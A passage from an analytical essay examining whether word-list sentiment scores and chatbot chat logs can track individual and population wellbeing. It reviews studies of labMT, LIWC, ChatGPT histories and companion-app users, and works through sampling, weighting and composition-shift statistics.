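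Profanity was a major reason for Louisiana's low score. This is weak evidence of unhappiness, because people also swear among friends. Jaidka and colleagues make the same point about slang that some Black Twitter users write playfully. The labMT raters, who saw each word alone, found this slang offensive. A word list can therefore give a community a lower happiness score because of its dialect.

The criterion can't explain why the relation with income reversed, but the word tables in the 2013 study suggest how a reversal could happen. Mitchell and colleagues also found "me", "love", "my", "like" and "you" to be more common in cities with fewer graduates, as the county study would lead one to expect. But "hate", "tired", "stupid" and "bored" were more common there too, while people in cities with more graduates wrote more about cafes, yoga and wine, all of which have ratings above 6. A city's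 total score depends on the balance of these differences, so the relation could go either way with a different mix of places, years or users.

The formula may also matter. Mitchell and colleagues used the ordinary labMT average, h, which divides by the number of scored words. Jaidka and colleagues describe multiplying each word's frequency by its rating minus the list's average, m, and adding up the results. If k is the share of all words that the list scores, their sum equals k(h − m). Suppose m is 5.4 and two counties both have h = 6.0, but k is 0.30 in one and 0.33 in the other. Their sums are 0.180 and 0.198, a difference of 10%, although their ordinary averages are identical. Counties where people write "me" and "love" a lot could score higher for this reason. The ordinary average might therefore do better than −0.27, and rerunning the comparison with it would show whether it does.

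Other comparisons across places give little reason for optimism. Kjell and colleagues describe a study of San Diego neighbourhoods in which higher labMT scores were associated with worse self-reported mental health, though the association disappeared after adjustment for neighbourhood characteristics. In Turkey, an index built by applying a sentiment dictionary to 35 million tweets did not correlate significantly with a wellbeing survey of the provinces.

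### Following a country from day to day

The best results come from comparisons over time. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (2022) compared survey answers from readers of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* with text from the newspaper's discussion forums. From November 11 to 30, 2020, a short survey under the newspaper's online articles asked readers whether their mood on the previous day had been good or bad, with four possible answers. It received 268,128 responses. The study scored the forum text by combining a German version of LIWC with a neural sentiment model. Kjell and colleagues report that the daily scores correlated with daily mood at 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.97.

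The researchers then registered their method in advance and applied it to more than 500,000 Austrian tweets from the same days. The correlation with the newspaper survey was 0.63, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.84. Some drop was likely, because Twitter users and *Der Standard* readers are different groups, while the forum posts and the survey answers came from the same readership. For any two days, the one with the better Twitter score would also have the better surveyed mood about 72% of the time, compared with 88% for the forum. (This assumes roughly normal distributions.)

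Twenty days is a short period, and days close together tend to be similar, so the data contain less independent evidence than the intervals imply. Part of the agreement could also come from a weekly cycle, if people feel better and write more cheerfully at weekends. Austria tightened its lockdown on November 17, about a week into the survey, so mood may have changed more than in an ordinary month, which would make a correlation easier to find.

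Kjell and colleagues describe a longer British comparison, in which the *World Happiness Report 2022* compared joy on Twitter with happiness in YouGov's weekly survey from November 2020 to June 2021. The correlation was 0.55, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.75. The analysis used LIWC and a neural language model, and estimated emotion separately for men and women before combining the results. If each gender has a fixed weight in the total, a change in the proportion of men among those posting cannot affect it, even if the analysis measures men's emotions less accurately.

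Sampling error in the survey limits how high such a correlation can go. YouGov surveys about 2,000 people each week. If half of them say they are happy, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so some of the week-to-week change is sampling noise that no text score could predict.

*Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (2021) also used YouGov's weekly mood data. *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2024) used language models rather than word counts. It adapted the models to tweets from different periods, asked them YouGov's own survey questions, and compared their answers for "scared" and "sad" with the survey results.

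### Can a score fail across places and still follow change?

It can, at least in principle. The earlier model of a daily score can be written, in a simpler form, for a place i at a time t:

S(i,t) = a(i) + bW(i,t) + noise

Here S is the score, W is wellbeing, and a(i) is the part of the score that comes from local habits, such as how often people write "lol". Across places, the covariance between score and wellbeing is

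Cov(S, W) = Cov(a, W) + b × Var(W)

It turns negative if local habits raise scores enough in places with low wellbeing, even though b is positive. When an operator compares one place with itself at a later date, a(i) cancels. If the share of happy people in the poorer county of the invented example rises from 70% to 80%, its score correctly rises, by 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 points. The county result therefore doesn't prove that labMT would fail to follow a population over time.

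This defence works only if b is positive and a(i) stays constant, and there is little evidence that either is true for labMT. The near-zero correlation among Facebook users doesn't disprove a positive b, because people have their own stable writing habits, just as counties do. To estimate b, researchers would need to score the same people repeatedly and see whether a person's words become less happy when that person feels worse. The county data from two periods can't replace such a test, because the published correlations compare counties within each period and don't show whether a county's score rose when its residents became happier.

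The Austrian and British results don't validate labMT either, because both studies used LIWC together with neural models. They show that text can track a country's mood when the method uses context, which is encouraging for trained models. Many earlier time series had much weaker support. In a Chinese study of 63,505 blog posts, for instance, the researchers checked whether the highs and lows matched national events. That check is easy to pass, because people write about national events however they feel. The word "happy" is also bound to peak on January 1, when people wish each other a happy new year.

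In 2014, Wang and colleagues compared Facebook's happiness index with life satisfaction surveys over time. According to Kjell and colleagues, people reported higher satisfaction in periods with more negative words. The correlation was 0.13 across days, 0.37 across weeks and 0.72 across months, while positive words showed no significant relation. Averaging over longer periods removed noise, but the remaining correlation was in the wrong direction. Life satisfaction is a demanding criterion for emotion words, and a monthly comparison usually has few data points, so the 0.72 may exaggerate the problem. Still, the result shows that a word index can rise when life satisfaction falls, even when it compares a population with itself.

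The assumption that habits stay constant has also failed on Twitter. Kjell and colleagues cite evidence that the company made undocumented changes to how it processed tweets, such as applying different language filters, and that these changes caused sudden jumps in word frequencies. In the comparison of six lexicons, labMT and ANEW gave opposite results on whether Twitter was happier or sadder in 2014 than over the whole period, so at least one of them must have been wrong about the direction of change.

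Google Flu Trends had a similar weakness. It estimated flu cases from the number of searches for related words, and could detect an outbreak up to a week before official reports. But it couldn't distinguish searches by people who were ill from searches by people who were worried about bird flu, and in 2013 its estimates were nearly double those from health systems. The error was discovered because doctors' offices and clinics were still counting patients.

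## What studies of chatbot users found

Researchers can check whether a lexicon tracks chatbot users' wellbeing by asking the users how they feel. No published study appears to have done this with ordinary chatbot conversations for labMT or any other lexicon whose words were chosen by frequency.

A few studies come close to testing whether lexicon scores track chatbot users' wellbeing. Quan and colleagues compared the NRC lexicon with self-rated valence, but they had asked people to describe emotional events. *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (2014) used LIWC and a classifier based on ANEW to analyse people's chats with a bot. Participants also reported whether they had enjoyed the chat, but that is different from being in a good mood.

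The data for a direct test already exist. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of the companion service Character.AI on topics that included their wellbeing, and collected 464,687 messages from 237 of them. Anyone with access to those messages could score them with labMT in an afternoon.

Until someone does, we have to rely on other evidence. Studies that ran LIWC on real logs show whether word counts contain any information about users' feelings. Studies that had a language model rate sentiment give a rough upper limit on how well labMT could perform, because a word list is unlikely to detect feelings in a text's tone that a language model, which is much better at interpreting text, misses.

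### Depression symptoms in ChatGPT histories

The most useful logs come from *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 766 ChatGPT users in the US, UK and Canada through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. All of them completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, and donated their chat histories, which contained 187,093 conversations. People willing to share this information may be unusual. On the PHQ-8, 195 participants (25.5%) scored 10 or more.

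The researchers ran LIWC on each person's messages and correlated its categories with being in the higher-scoring group:

| Category in users' messages | Correlation with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more |
|---|---|
| "She" and "he" words | 0.19 |
| All pronouns | 0.16 |
| Negation | 0.12 |
| Focus on the past | 0.12 |
| Anxiety words | 0.12 |
| "I" words | 0.12 |
| Reward words | −0.09 |
| Work | −0.11 |
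| Lifestyle (a broad category that includes work) | −0.13 |

Anxiety is the only emotion category listed for users' messages. The list omits general positive or negative tone, the LIWC measure closest to a labMT score. Tone may still have been related to symptoms, because the list contains only the features the researchers used to interpret their result. But they also remark that the higher-scoring group's language was not uniformly more negative.

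The listed features suggest that people with more symptoms talked about different things. The word most strongly associated with the higher-scoring group was "her". A language model labelled 4.4% of that group's conversations as being about interpersonal problems, compared with 2.2% of everyone else's. Someone who asks ChatGPT what her sister meant by a text message will use many pronouns and few words about work, whether or not she uses any unpleasant words.

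labMT would handle these differences badly. It rates "me" 6.58 and "not" 3.86, so in a text that averages 5.9, each extra "me" raises the score by a third as much as each extra "not" lowers it. The higher-scoring group used more first-person pronouns and more negation, and in a labMT average the two would partly cancel. An operator would learn more by counting the categories separately.

### How well the words predicted symptoms

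Sehgal and colleagues also trained models to predict who scored 10 or more, and tested them on people who were not in the training data. The best model used LIWC categories from users' messages and reached an AUROC of 0.591. Given one person who scored 10 or more and one who scored lower, it would rank the higher scorer above the other about 59% of the time.

Even that modest figure may be partly due to gender, which the LIWC categories could help reveal. Women made up 58.5% of the higher-scoring group and 43.4% of the other, so a model based only on whether someone was a woman would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.585 − 0.434)/2, or about 0.575. Gender doesn't fully explain the result, because the gap in first-person pronouns shrank only from 5.5 to 4.7 per 1,000 words when the researchers adjusted for gender and other characteristics.

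When users chatted was about as informative as the words they used. The higher-scoring group had 14.2% of its conversations between 11 pm and 5 am, compared with 9.7% for the other group, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations. If the values were roughly normally distributed, and one user were picked at random from each group, the user from the higher-scoring group would have the larger share of night-time conversations about 60% of the time. An operator could compute this share without reading any messages, but some people are also up at night because they work night shifts or have young babies.

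One difficulty is that the PHQ-8 covers two weeks, whereas the median history covered 13 months. Sehgal and colleagues therefore repeated their group comparisons with only recent conversations:

| Measure | Gap, whole history | Gap, past 90 days | Gap, past 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Absolutist words, such as "always" | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Share of conversations about mental health | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
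| Share about loneliness or isolation | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

(The gaps are in standard deviations.) Over the past 14 days, the groups still differed significantly in both topic shares but not in either word count. The word counts may reflect a lasting way of writing more than current symptoms. They may also be noisy, since the median participant had only seven conversations in that period.

Seven conversations also contain very little direct evidence. In the higher-scoring group, 6.7% of conversations in the two-week window were about mental health, so a person with seven conversations would have had, on average, about 0.5 conversations about mental health (7 × 0.067).

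### Screening 1,000 users

At its default cutoff, the best model had a precision of 0.341 and a recall of 0.487. It found just under half of the people with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, and about a third of the people it flagged had such a score. These figures depend on how common symptoms are. In the study, the model wrongly flagged about 32% of people below the threshold. If that rate and the recall stay the same, 1,000 users would produce these results:

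| | 25.5% have symptoms, as in the study | 10% have symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Users with symptoms | 255 | 100 |
| Flagged | 364 | 338 |
| Flagged correctly | 124 | 49 |
| Flagged wrongly | 240 | 289 |
| Missed | 131 | 51 |
| Precision | 34% | 14% |

A random sample of 364 users from the first population would include 93 with symptoms, so the model finds 31 more. In the second population, about six of every seven flags would be wrong. A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss even more people with symptoms. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is too weak for screening or triage, and the calculation supports their conclusion.

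labMT would probably do worse. The LIWC model could give each category its own weight and learned those weights from people who had taken the questionnaire, while labMT combines everything into one average with weights that were fixed in advance.

### More happy words and more unhappy ones

A smaller study shows another way an average can lose information. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 about attachment anxiety, a tendency to fear abandonment and seek reassurance in close relationships. They also analysed 19,930 messages from the 105 chat histories that were long enough and mainly in English. They kept only messages of fewer than 20 words to exclude pasted homework and code.

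More anxious users wrote more negative emotion words (r = 0.30), but also more positive ones (r = 0.28). Total emotion words, which LIWC counts whether positive or negative, had the strongest correlation with anxiety (r = 0.31). In a labMT average, the positive and negative words would tend to cancel out. If an anxious user added one "love" (8.42) for every "anxious" (3.42), the added words would average 5.92, close to the 5.86 of ordinary tweets in the parks study, so the score would barely move.

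Wang and colleagues also computed scores with the NRC lexicon, which, like labMT, uses crowd ratings. However, they describe associations with the survey only for LIWC categories. Correlating the NRC scores with the survey would have been the closest thing yet to a check of labMT.

The study shows that people's psychology is reflected in their chats even when those chats are mostly practical. In a sample of 100 messages from users with high attachment anxiety, 59 asked for technical or homework help and only 13 expressed something personal, such as "i miss my ex and i can't sleep because of it". With 105 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.31 runs from about 0.13 to 0.47. The study can't show that word use changes with a person's mood, because attachment anxiety is a fairly stable trait.

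In the same survey, about 39% of participants found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people, and this preference was stronger among more anxious participants (r = 0.44). Two equally unhappy users could therefore disclose very different amounts about their unhappiness in their chat logs.

### Sentiment and happiness after a conversation

The best evidence that the tone of people's writing tracks how they feel comes from an experiment by Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*. They had 334 people chat with GPT-4 about three randomly assigned topics for about five minutes each. Another 193 people wrote short journal entries on all the topics, which ranged from gratitude and a perfect day to guilt, depression and hurt feelings. After each conversation or entry, participants rated their current happiness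 from 0 to 100, and a separate copy of GPT-4 rated the sentiment of their text from 0 to 10.

The researchers explain happiness by "sentiment prediction errors". Their model assumes that people expect their first message to be neutral, with a score of 5, and expect later ones to match the first. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the sentiment of the first message, the middle ones (averaged) and the last, the fitted model is

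happiness = constant + 2.20(s₁ − 5) + 0.55(s₂ − s₁) + 0.97(s₃ − s₁)

Collecting the terms gives

happiness = another constant + 0.68s₁ + 0.55s₂ + 0.97s₃

The two versions make identical predictions, so the result doesn't depend on whether people have such expectations. A conversation in which every message is one point more positive goes with happiness about 2.2 points higher. That is small next to the model's typical error of 23 points on conversations it had not seen. A simpler version of the model had an error of 24 points, but it also used sentiment, so the comparison doesn't show how much sentiment contributed.

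The assigned topics probably produced much of this link. Someone asked to describe being hurt will write something negative and may well feel worse afterwards, and the model has no term for topic. Going by the published test statistic, topic accounted for about 28% of the variation in each person's happiness ratings among the journal writers. In ordinary use, a topic can make someone's writing more negative without making them feel worse, as the nurse's question about cancer drugs shows.

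In the study's most convincing result, Heffner and colleagues used the model they had fitted to the chats to predict each journal writer's average happiness. The predictions correlated with the actual averages at r = 0.47. Assuming roughly normal distributions, the model would rank two randomly chosen writers in the right order about 66% of the time. Topics can't explain this result because all the journal writers had the same ones. Those who wrote more positively about the same things tended to be happier.

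This supports the fourth premise for people writing about their own lives. Almost every prompt asked them to do so, and the chatbot's hidden instructions told it to be "empathic and therapeutic" and to help users explore their emotions. labMT would also have had little text to score, because a journal entry contained about 12 words after the researchers removed common ones such as "the", and a person's twelve entries on the compared topics came to roughly 145. Even if labMT scored all of these words and they were independent, the standard error would be 1.5/√145, or 0.12 points, compared with a gap of 0.17 between good and bad film reviews.

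The correlation between sentiment and happiness would be much weaker in a chat log made up mostly of tasks. Suppose only one message in ten is personal, and the sentiment of the rest varies as much as it did in the journal entries but is unrelated to the writer's happiness. With the same number of messages, the correlation would fall from 0.47 to about 0.05. Averaging more messages per person would raise it, but only to the extent that the errors are random.

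The chatbot also influenced what users wrote. The sentiment of a user's message followed the chatbot's previous message (a standardised effect of about 0.35) more closely than the user's own previous message (0.21), and the chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases. A model update that makes replies more cheerful could therefore raise users' sentiment scores. It might also make users happier, since happiness was higher after chatting than after journaling for nine of the twelve topics. But participants rated their happiness only after each conversation, so the experiment can't show whether their mood rose along with the tone of their messages.

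### When tone changes more than mood

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, measured both at the start and end of a session. Chinese university students spent 30 days practising mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to regulate their emotions. Thirteen of those who finished had used a general chatbot, and 14 a chatbot that guided them through structured exercises. Before and after practising, they chose one of five emojis to show their mood, and a neural model scored the sentiment of their first and last messages. Both scales ran from 0 to 10:

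| Average change within a session | Structured chatbot | General chatbot | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of messages | +4.28 | +1.59 | 0.02 |
| Self-reported mood | +0.61 | +0.14 | 0.23 |

An operator who compared the two chatbots by their users' tone would have concluded that one was clearly better. The users' own mood ratings favored the same chatbot, but they were too uncertain to confirm a difference, and the median change in mood was zero in both groups. With only 27 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference in mood. The emoji scale was also coarse, with steps of 2.5 points.

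The neural model's scores agreed well with those of two human raters (an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the text did become much more positive, even though people reported feeling only slightly better. A likely reason for the gap is that the structured chatbot asked about a difficult situation and then had the student apply a skill to it, so the last message would often be an answer to an exercise.

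In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) had 100 employees of a technology company discuss a stressful situation with a chatbot. The chatbot's first seven questions were about what was troubling them, and its last few asked how they might see it as a challenge or an opportunity. Self-reported stress fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale, and negative sentiment, as measured by classifiers, was lower at the end than at the start. Both measures improved for the group, but people who answered the questions as asked would have sounded more positive at the end even if they felt no better. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the fall in stress might have happened without the chatbot.

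These results back up Anthropic's caution about the slight rise in sentiment within support conversations. They also suggest that an operator should avoid comparing the tone of two chatbots, or two versions of one, if the two lead users through different kinds of conversation.

### Outside readers and dissatisfied users

Human readers may also miss the feelings that these scores miss. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people write to what they believed was an automated customer service agent, but a person wrote the replies. Participants later labelled the emotions in their first conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same messages. Agreement was poor, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

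More than 70% of the labels for relief and fear came from the participant alone, while 56% of those for gratitude came only from an outsider. Labat and colleagues suggest that the outsiders relied on phrases like "thank you", which also cause errors in word-list scores. However, the participants were acting out scenarios, and customers who had actually lost luggage might express their feelings more plainly.

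*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) reports a similar problem with written posts. Agreement between writers' own emotion labels and outsiders' labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, another index on which 0 means chance agreement. Language models did better than human readers for most emotions, but their agreement with the writers was still low to fair.

A user's reaction to the chatbot's last reply should be easier to detect than a mood that comes from elsewhere, because the log contains its cause. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested this on 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came immediately after such a reply. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the precision averaged over all cutoffs. Random guessing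 would score 17.8%.

| What the program saw | Small trained language model | GPT-5.1 without examples | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| User's next message | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Reply and next message | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| User's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

The best result, about 33%, is well above chance but modest. It may be slightly too high, because messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data. The small trained model did almost as well when given only ChatGPT's reply, so the user's next message added very little to its performance.

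Some of the dissatisfied messages show why. One user asked for an Instagram bio, got one, and replied "SHORTER". Another asked for "10 more" ideas and then "5 more". None of these messages contains a word for a feeling, and a satisfied user might have typed any of them.

The anomaly detector, which looks for messages unlike the others, improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when it was also given the user's previous message. A sudden change in how someone writes can therefore reveal what a single message doesn't. This is some support for comparing users' messages with their own earlier ones, although the detector used the full wording rather than a happiness score. There was no such improvement in Polish or Japanese, for which Saito and colleagues had only 20 and 26 conversations.

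Some researchers ask chatbot users directly how they feel. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, describes emotions as "only weakly expressed in text" and measures them with frequent emoji reports and a PHQ-8 at the start, after one week and after two. Scoring the same people's messages over those two weeks would show whether their words change when their depressive symptoms do, which a single questionnaire can't show.

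### From individuals to a population

None of these studies supports using word scores to judge individual users, but the case for averages is better. Suppose the LIWC model from the ChatGPT study runs on a million people, and the share with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more rises from 10% to 12%. The model flags 48.7% of people with symptoms and 32.1% of everyone else, so the share it flags rises by

0.02 × (0.487 − 0.321) = 0.0033

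or about a third of a percentage point. The standard error of that share is only about 0.05 percentage points, so the operator would see the rise clearly, even though most of the individual flags are wrong.

The calculation assumes that the model's error rates stay constant. If the false alarm rate rose from 32.1% to 32.5%, the flagged share would rise by the same amount even if nobody's symptoms changed. The model associates less talk of work with depression, so the false alarm rate could rise that much over a summer when people ask fewer work questions.

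## Who is in the logs, and what moves the average

The fifth premise is that changes in the average score across all logs track changes in the population's wellbeing. This can fail even if every message gets the right score, because the average also depends on who writes, how much they write and what they write about. Outside researchers rarely see a provider's full logs, so they mostly rely on public or donated collections, each of which leaves out different people.

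### Where chat logs come from

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains chats from people who used ChatGPT models for free on a public web page and agreed to have their conversations published. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains chats from websites where people try out and compare models. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations that people had shared by public link and that the researchers found in a web archive. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) uses InVivoGPT, a collection of ChatGPT histories that 300 people were paid to donate. OpenAI publishes statistics from a random sample of its own logs.

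| Collection | Size | Period | Who or what is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 1.04 million conversations, 204,736 internet addresses | April 2023 to April 2024 | Casual users |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations, 210,479 users | April to August 2023 | Everyday use |
| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations, mostly without user identifiers | April 2023 to October 2025 | Private, dull or failed chats |
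| InVivoGPT | 138,231 conversations, 300 users | December 2022 to January 2026 | Light users and people unwilling to share |
| OpenAI's sample | 100,000 conversations a month | From July 2024 | Under-18s, deleted chats, business accounts |

(InVivoGPT's often-quoted figure of 825,000 counts single exchanges, each a message and its reply.)

Zhao and colleagues think that most WildChat users have some connection to the IT community, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to say things they would avoid saying on a site that requires registration. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with chats from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot's, while programming made up 14.5% of WildChat's and 5.1% of Copilot's.

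Much of the larger release comes from programs rather than people chatting. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of its conversations began with a 500-character block that appeared in at least 100 conversations, usually because a program was sending the same instructions repeatedly. The most common block set up a character called Zexy for a gaming group and opened 200,698 conversations, or 6.3% of the total. If those conversations scored 6.4 and the rest 5.9, they would raise the overall average by 0.03 points. Most of the common blocks came in short bursts, so the daily average would jump when a burst started and drop when it stopped.

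LMSYS-Chat-1M covers only five months, and its developers say most of its users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) therefore treats the chats as evaluation sessions. A user who insults the model in such a session may be testing how it responds rather than expressing anger.

ShareChat has a different bias, because people choose what to share after seeing how the conversation went. Yan and colleagues expect it to contain too many successful or interesting chats and too few in which the model performed poorly. Frustrated users are probably rarer there than in a full log.

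The donated histories come closest to showing how someone uses a chatbot over the years. But Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and just 837 of the 2.6 million addresses in the larger WildChat release meet that standard. Only four of the 300 donors were 65 or older.

A provider's own logs avoid most of these problems, but its published figures still omit some users and conversations. According to OpenAI's *Data download*, the sample excludes users who opted out of model training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI banned or deactivated. Some of these gaps matter a lot for measuring wellbeing, because many young people ask chatbots for mental health advice, and users of any age may be especially likely to delete the conversations that reveal most about them.

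### Less happy users were more likely to donate

The 237 Character.AI users whose messages could provide a direct test of labMT are not typical of the 1,131 people in the survey, because people with lower wellbeing were more likely to donate their messages. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) reports a logistic regression in which wellbeing had a coefficient of −0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.07). With the other predictors held constant, a person one unit lower in wellbeing had about 21% higher odds of donating (e^0.19 = 1.21). Since 21% of participants donated, a one-unit drop would raise a typical person's probability of donating to about 24%.

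People who disclosed more about themselves to chatbots were more likely to donate their chats (coefficient 0.38). The donated chats are therefore probably more personal than the average Character.AI chat, which would make a word list look more useful than it is.

The supplement gives conflicting accounts of how intensively donors used the service. The table lists a coefficient of −0.57 for intensity, and according to its caption, heavier users donated less often. The text below cites the same table but describes donors as having higher intensity. Both could be true if the text compares donors with non-donors directly, because the regression coefficient is adjusted for disclosure and other traits. Otherwise, the error is more likely to be in the text, since the coefficient, its confidence interval (−0.75 to −0.38) and the caption are consistent with one another. It is therefore unclear whether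 the donated logs have too many heavy users or too few.

To adjust for donation bias, the researchers used a Heckman selection model, which has two equations:

- donation: a person donates if a + bz + u > 0
- outcome: y = c + dx + e

z stands for traits that predict donation, x for what the researchers measure in the chats, and y for an outcome such as wellbeing. The terms u and e contain everything unmeasured. If a bad month makes people unhappier and more willing to donate, then u and e are correlated and the donors' e no longer averages zero, which biases the estimate of d.

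The model corrects for this by adding the term ρσλ to the outcome equation, where ρ is the correlation between u and e, σ is the standard deviation of e, and λ = φ(a + bz)/Φ(a + bz). Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a + bz, and Φ is the area to the left of that point, which is also the person's predicted probability of donating. λ is 0.35 for a donor with a predicted probability of 80% and 1.40 for one with a predicted probability of 20%. The correction is larger for the second donor because someone who was unlikely to donate but did so probably had a strong unmeasured reason.

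The donation equation in the supplement includes time on the service, gender, age and relationship status, but omits wellbeing, disclosure and intensity, which all predicted donation in the regression. The correlation between the errors u and e can account for some of what is missing, but only if the errors are roughly normal. The method also works best with a trait that affects donation but has no direct effect on the outcome, and age and relationship status may well affect wellbeing directly. The correction is better than none, but the 237 volunteers still can't be treated as a random sample.

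An operator with full logs doesn't need donated logs, but it would face the same problem if it checked its scores against a survey that only some users answer.

### Distress changes how much people write

How people feel may also affect how often they appear in a log. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which found that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots and that this may make them lonelier over time. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that Character.AI users with few social ties who sought emotional support there had lower wellbeing. Other people may withdraw from everything, including chatbots, when they are depressed.

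Suppose 10% of users are unhappy and score 5.7, while the rest score 5.9. If everyone writes the same amount, the average is 5.88. If the unhappy users start writing twice as much, they produce 18% of the messages and the average falls to 5.864. If half of the unhappy users stop writing instead, the average rises to 5.889. In all three cases, the same number of people are unhappy, and how unhappy they are doesn't change.

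If unhappy users write more, counting each user once would correct the average. It would not account for users who stop writing, because they have no score. An operator could at least check whether users whose scores had recently fallen were more likely to stop.

### Counting messages or counting users

A message-weighted average gives every message equal weight, so it gives a heavy user more influence. A user-weighted average first computes a score for each user and then averages those scores. If user i writes nᵢ messages with an average score of sᵢ, and there are N users, the two are:

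- message-weighted: M = Σ nᵢsᵢ / Σ nᵢ
- user-weighted: U = Σ sᵢ / N

Suppose three people each write one message that scores 5.9, and a fourth writes seven that score 5.6. Then M is 5.69 and U is 5.825. In general, M − U equals the covariance between message count and score, divided by the average message count. The two averages are equal only if heavy and light users score the same on average. (Pooling all of a day's words, as the standard labMT formula does, gives even more weight to people who write or paste long messages.)

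Conversation counts are extremely unequal in WildChat. Karnam and colleagues report a mean of 1.8 conversations per address in the larger release, with a standard deviation of 247.9. A standard formula converts unequal weights into an effective number of equally weighted users: N/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The result is about 140 for WildChat's 2.6 million addresses and about 129 for the 300 donors, who averaged 461 conversations with a standard deviation of 531. So if each user has a stable tone, a few people's habits affect the average over all WildChat conversations almost as much as they affect the average over the donated histories. Some of WildChat's busiest addresses may be programs or shared networks. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 suspicious addresses, less than 0.2% of the total, which accounted for 677,000 conversations.

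User weighting has its own drawback. Nearly 95% of WildChat addresses have only one conversation, so a user-weighted average mostly describes people who tried the service once. Hicke and Tomlinson averaged each user's conversations within a day, then averaged that user's days, then averaged across users with similar activity levels. This prevents one busy afternoon or one very heavy user from dominating the result.

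The choice of weighting also affects published figures. OpenAI notes that some reported shares differ from those in its earlier study because its current data samples evenly over messages, while the earlier study took one message from each sampled conversation. For wellbeing, the user-weighted average is the better default because the question is about people. Plotting both averages takes little work, and if only the message-weighted line falls, the drop probably comes from heavy users.

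### When the mix of chats changes

Suppose personal chats score 5.6 on average and tasks score 5.9. If personal chats rise from 5% to 10% of the total, the average changes as follows:

- before: 0.05 × 5.6 + 0.95 × 5.9 = 5.885
- after: 0.10 × 5.6 + 0.90 × 5.9 = 5.870

The average falls by 0.015 points although nobody feels worse, an effect called a composition shift. With the standard error of 0.0005 from the earlier example of a million messages, the drop would be 30 times the standard error and would look like firm evidence of a decline in wellbeing.

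The share of personal chats can rise even if people don't have any more of them. Suppose 40 of every 100 chats are homework and 5 are personal. When school ends and the homework disappears, the 5 personal chats become 8.3% of the remaining 60, and the average happiness score falls from 5.885 to 5.875. The score recovers in September, and an operator might mistake the change for a summer drop in users' wellbeing.

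Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI reports that, among users with typically masculine or feminine names, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. This shift in users could affect a wellbeing score because programs miss more of men's negative emotions than women's. With the earlier invented miss rates of 30% for women and 37% for men, the program would detect 1.6% more negative messages after the shift, even if men and women were equally unhappy throughout.

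Post-stratification removes such effects by holding the mix constant. The operator divides the log into groups, computes each group's average S_g, and combines them with fixed weights W_g:

P = Σ W_g S_g

With weights fixed at 5% for personal chats and 95% for tasks, P stays at 5.885 in the example. To describe a wider population, such as all adults in a country, the operator can take the weights from a census instead.

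Weighting can't represent groups that are missing from the logs, and it gives the few members of small groups a lot of influence. If people aged 65 or over made up a fifth of the target population, each of the four such donors in InVivoGPT would have to count as 15 people. Weighting also doesn't correct words that the lexicon scores wrongly, which is why weighting Twitter users to match the census did not fix labMT's reversed correlation across counties.

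A more serious risk of holding the topic mix constant is that it would remove some evidence of distress along with the drift. Someone whose marriage is ending may stop asking about spreadsheets and start asking about loneliness, and that change of topic is part of the evidence. It is safer to fix the weights of traits that mood can't change, such as age, country and the date a user joined, and to plot topic shares separately.

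### Rare distress in a large average

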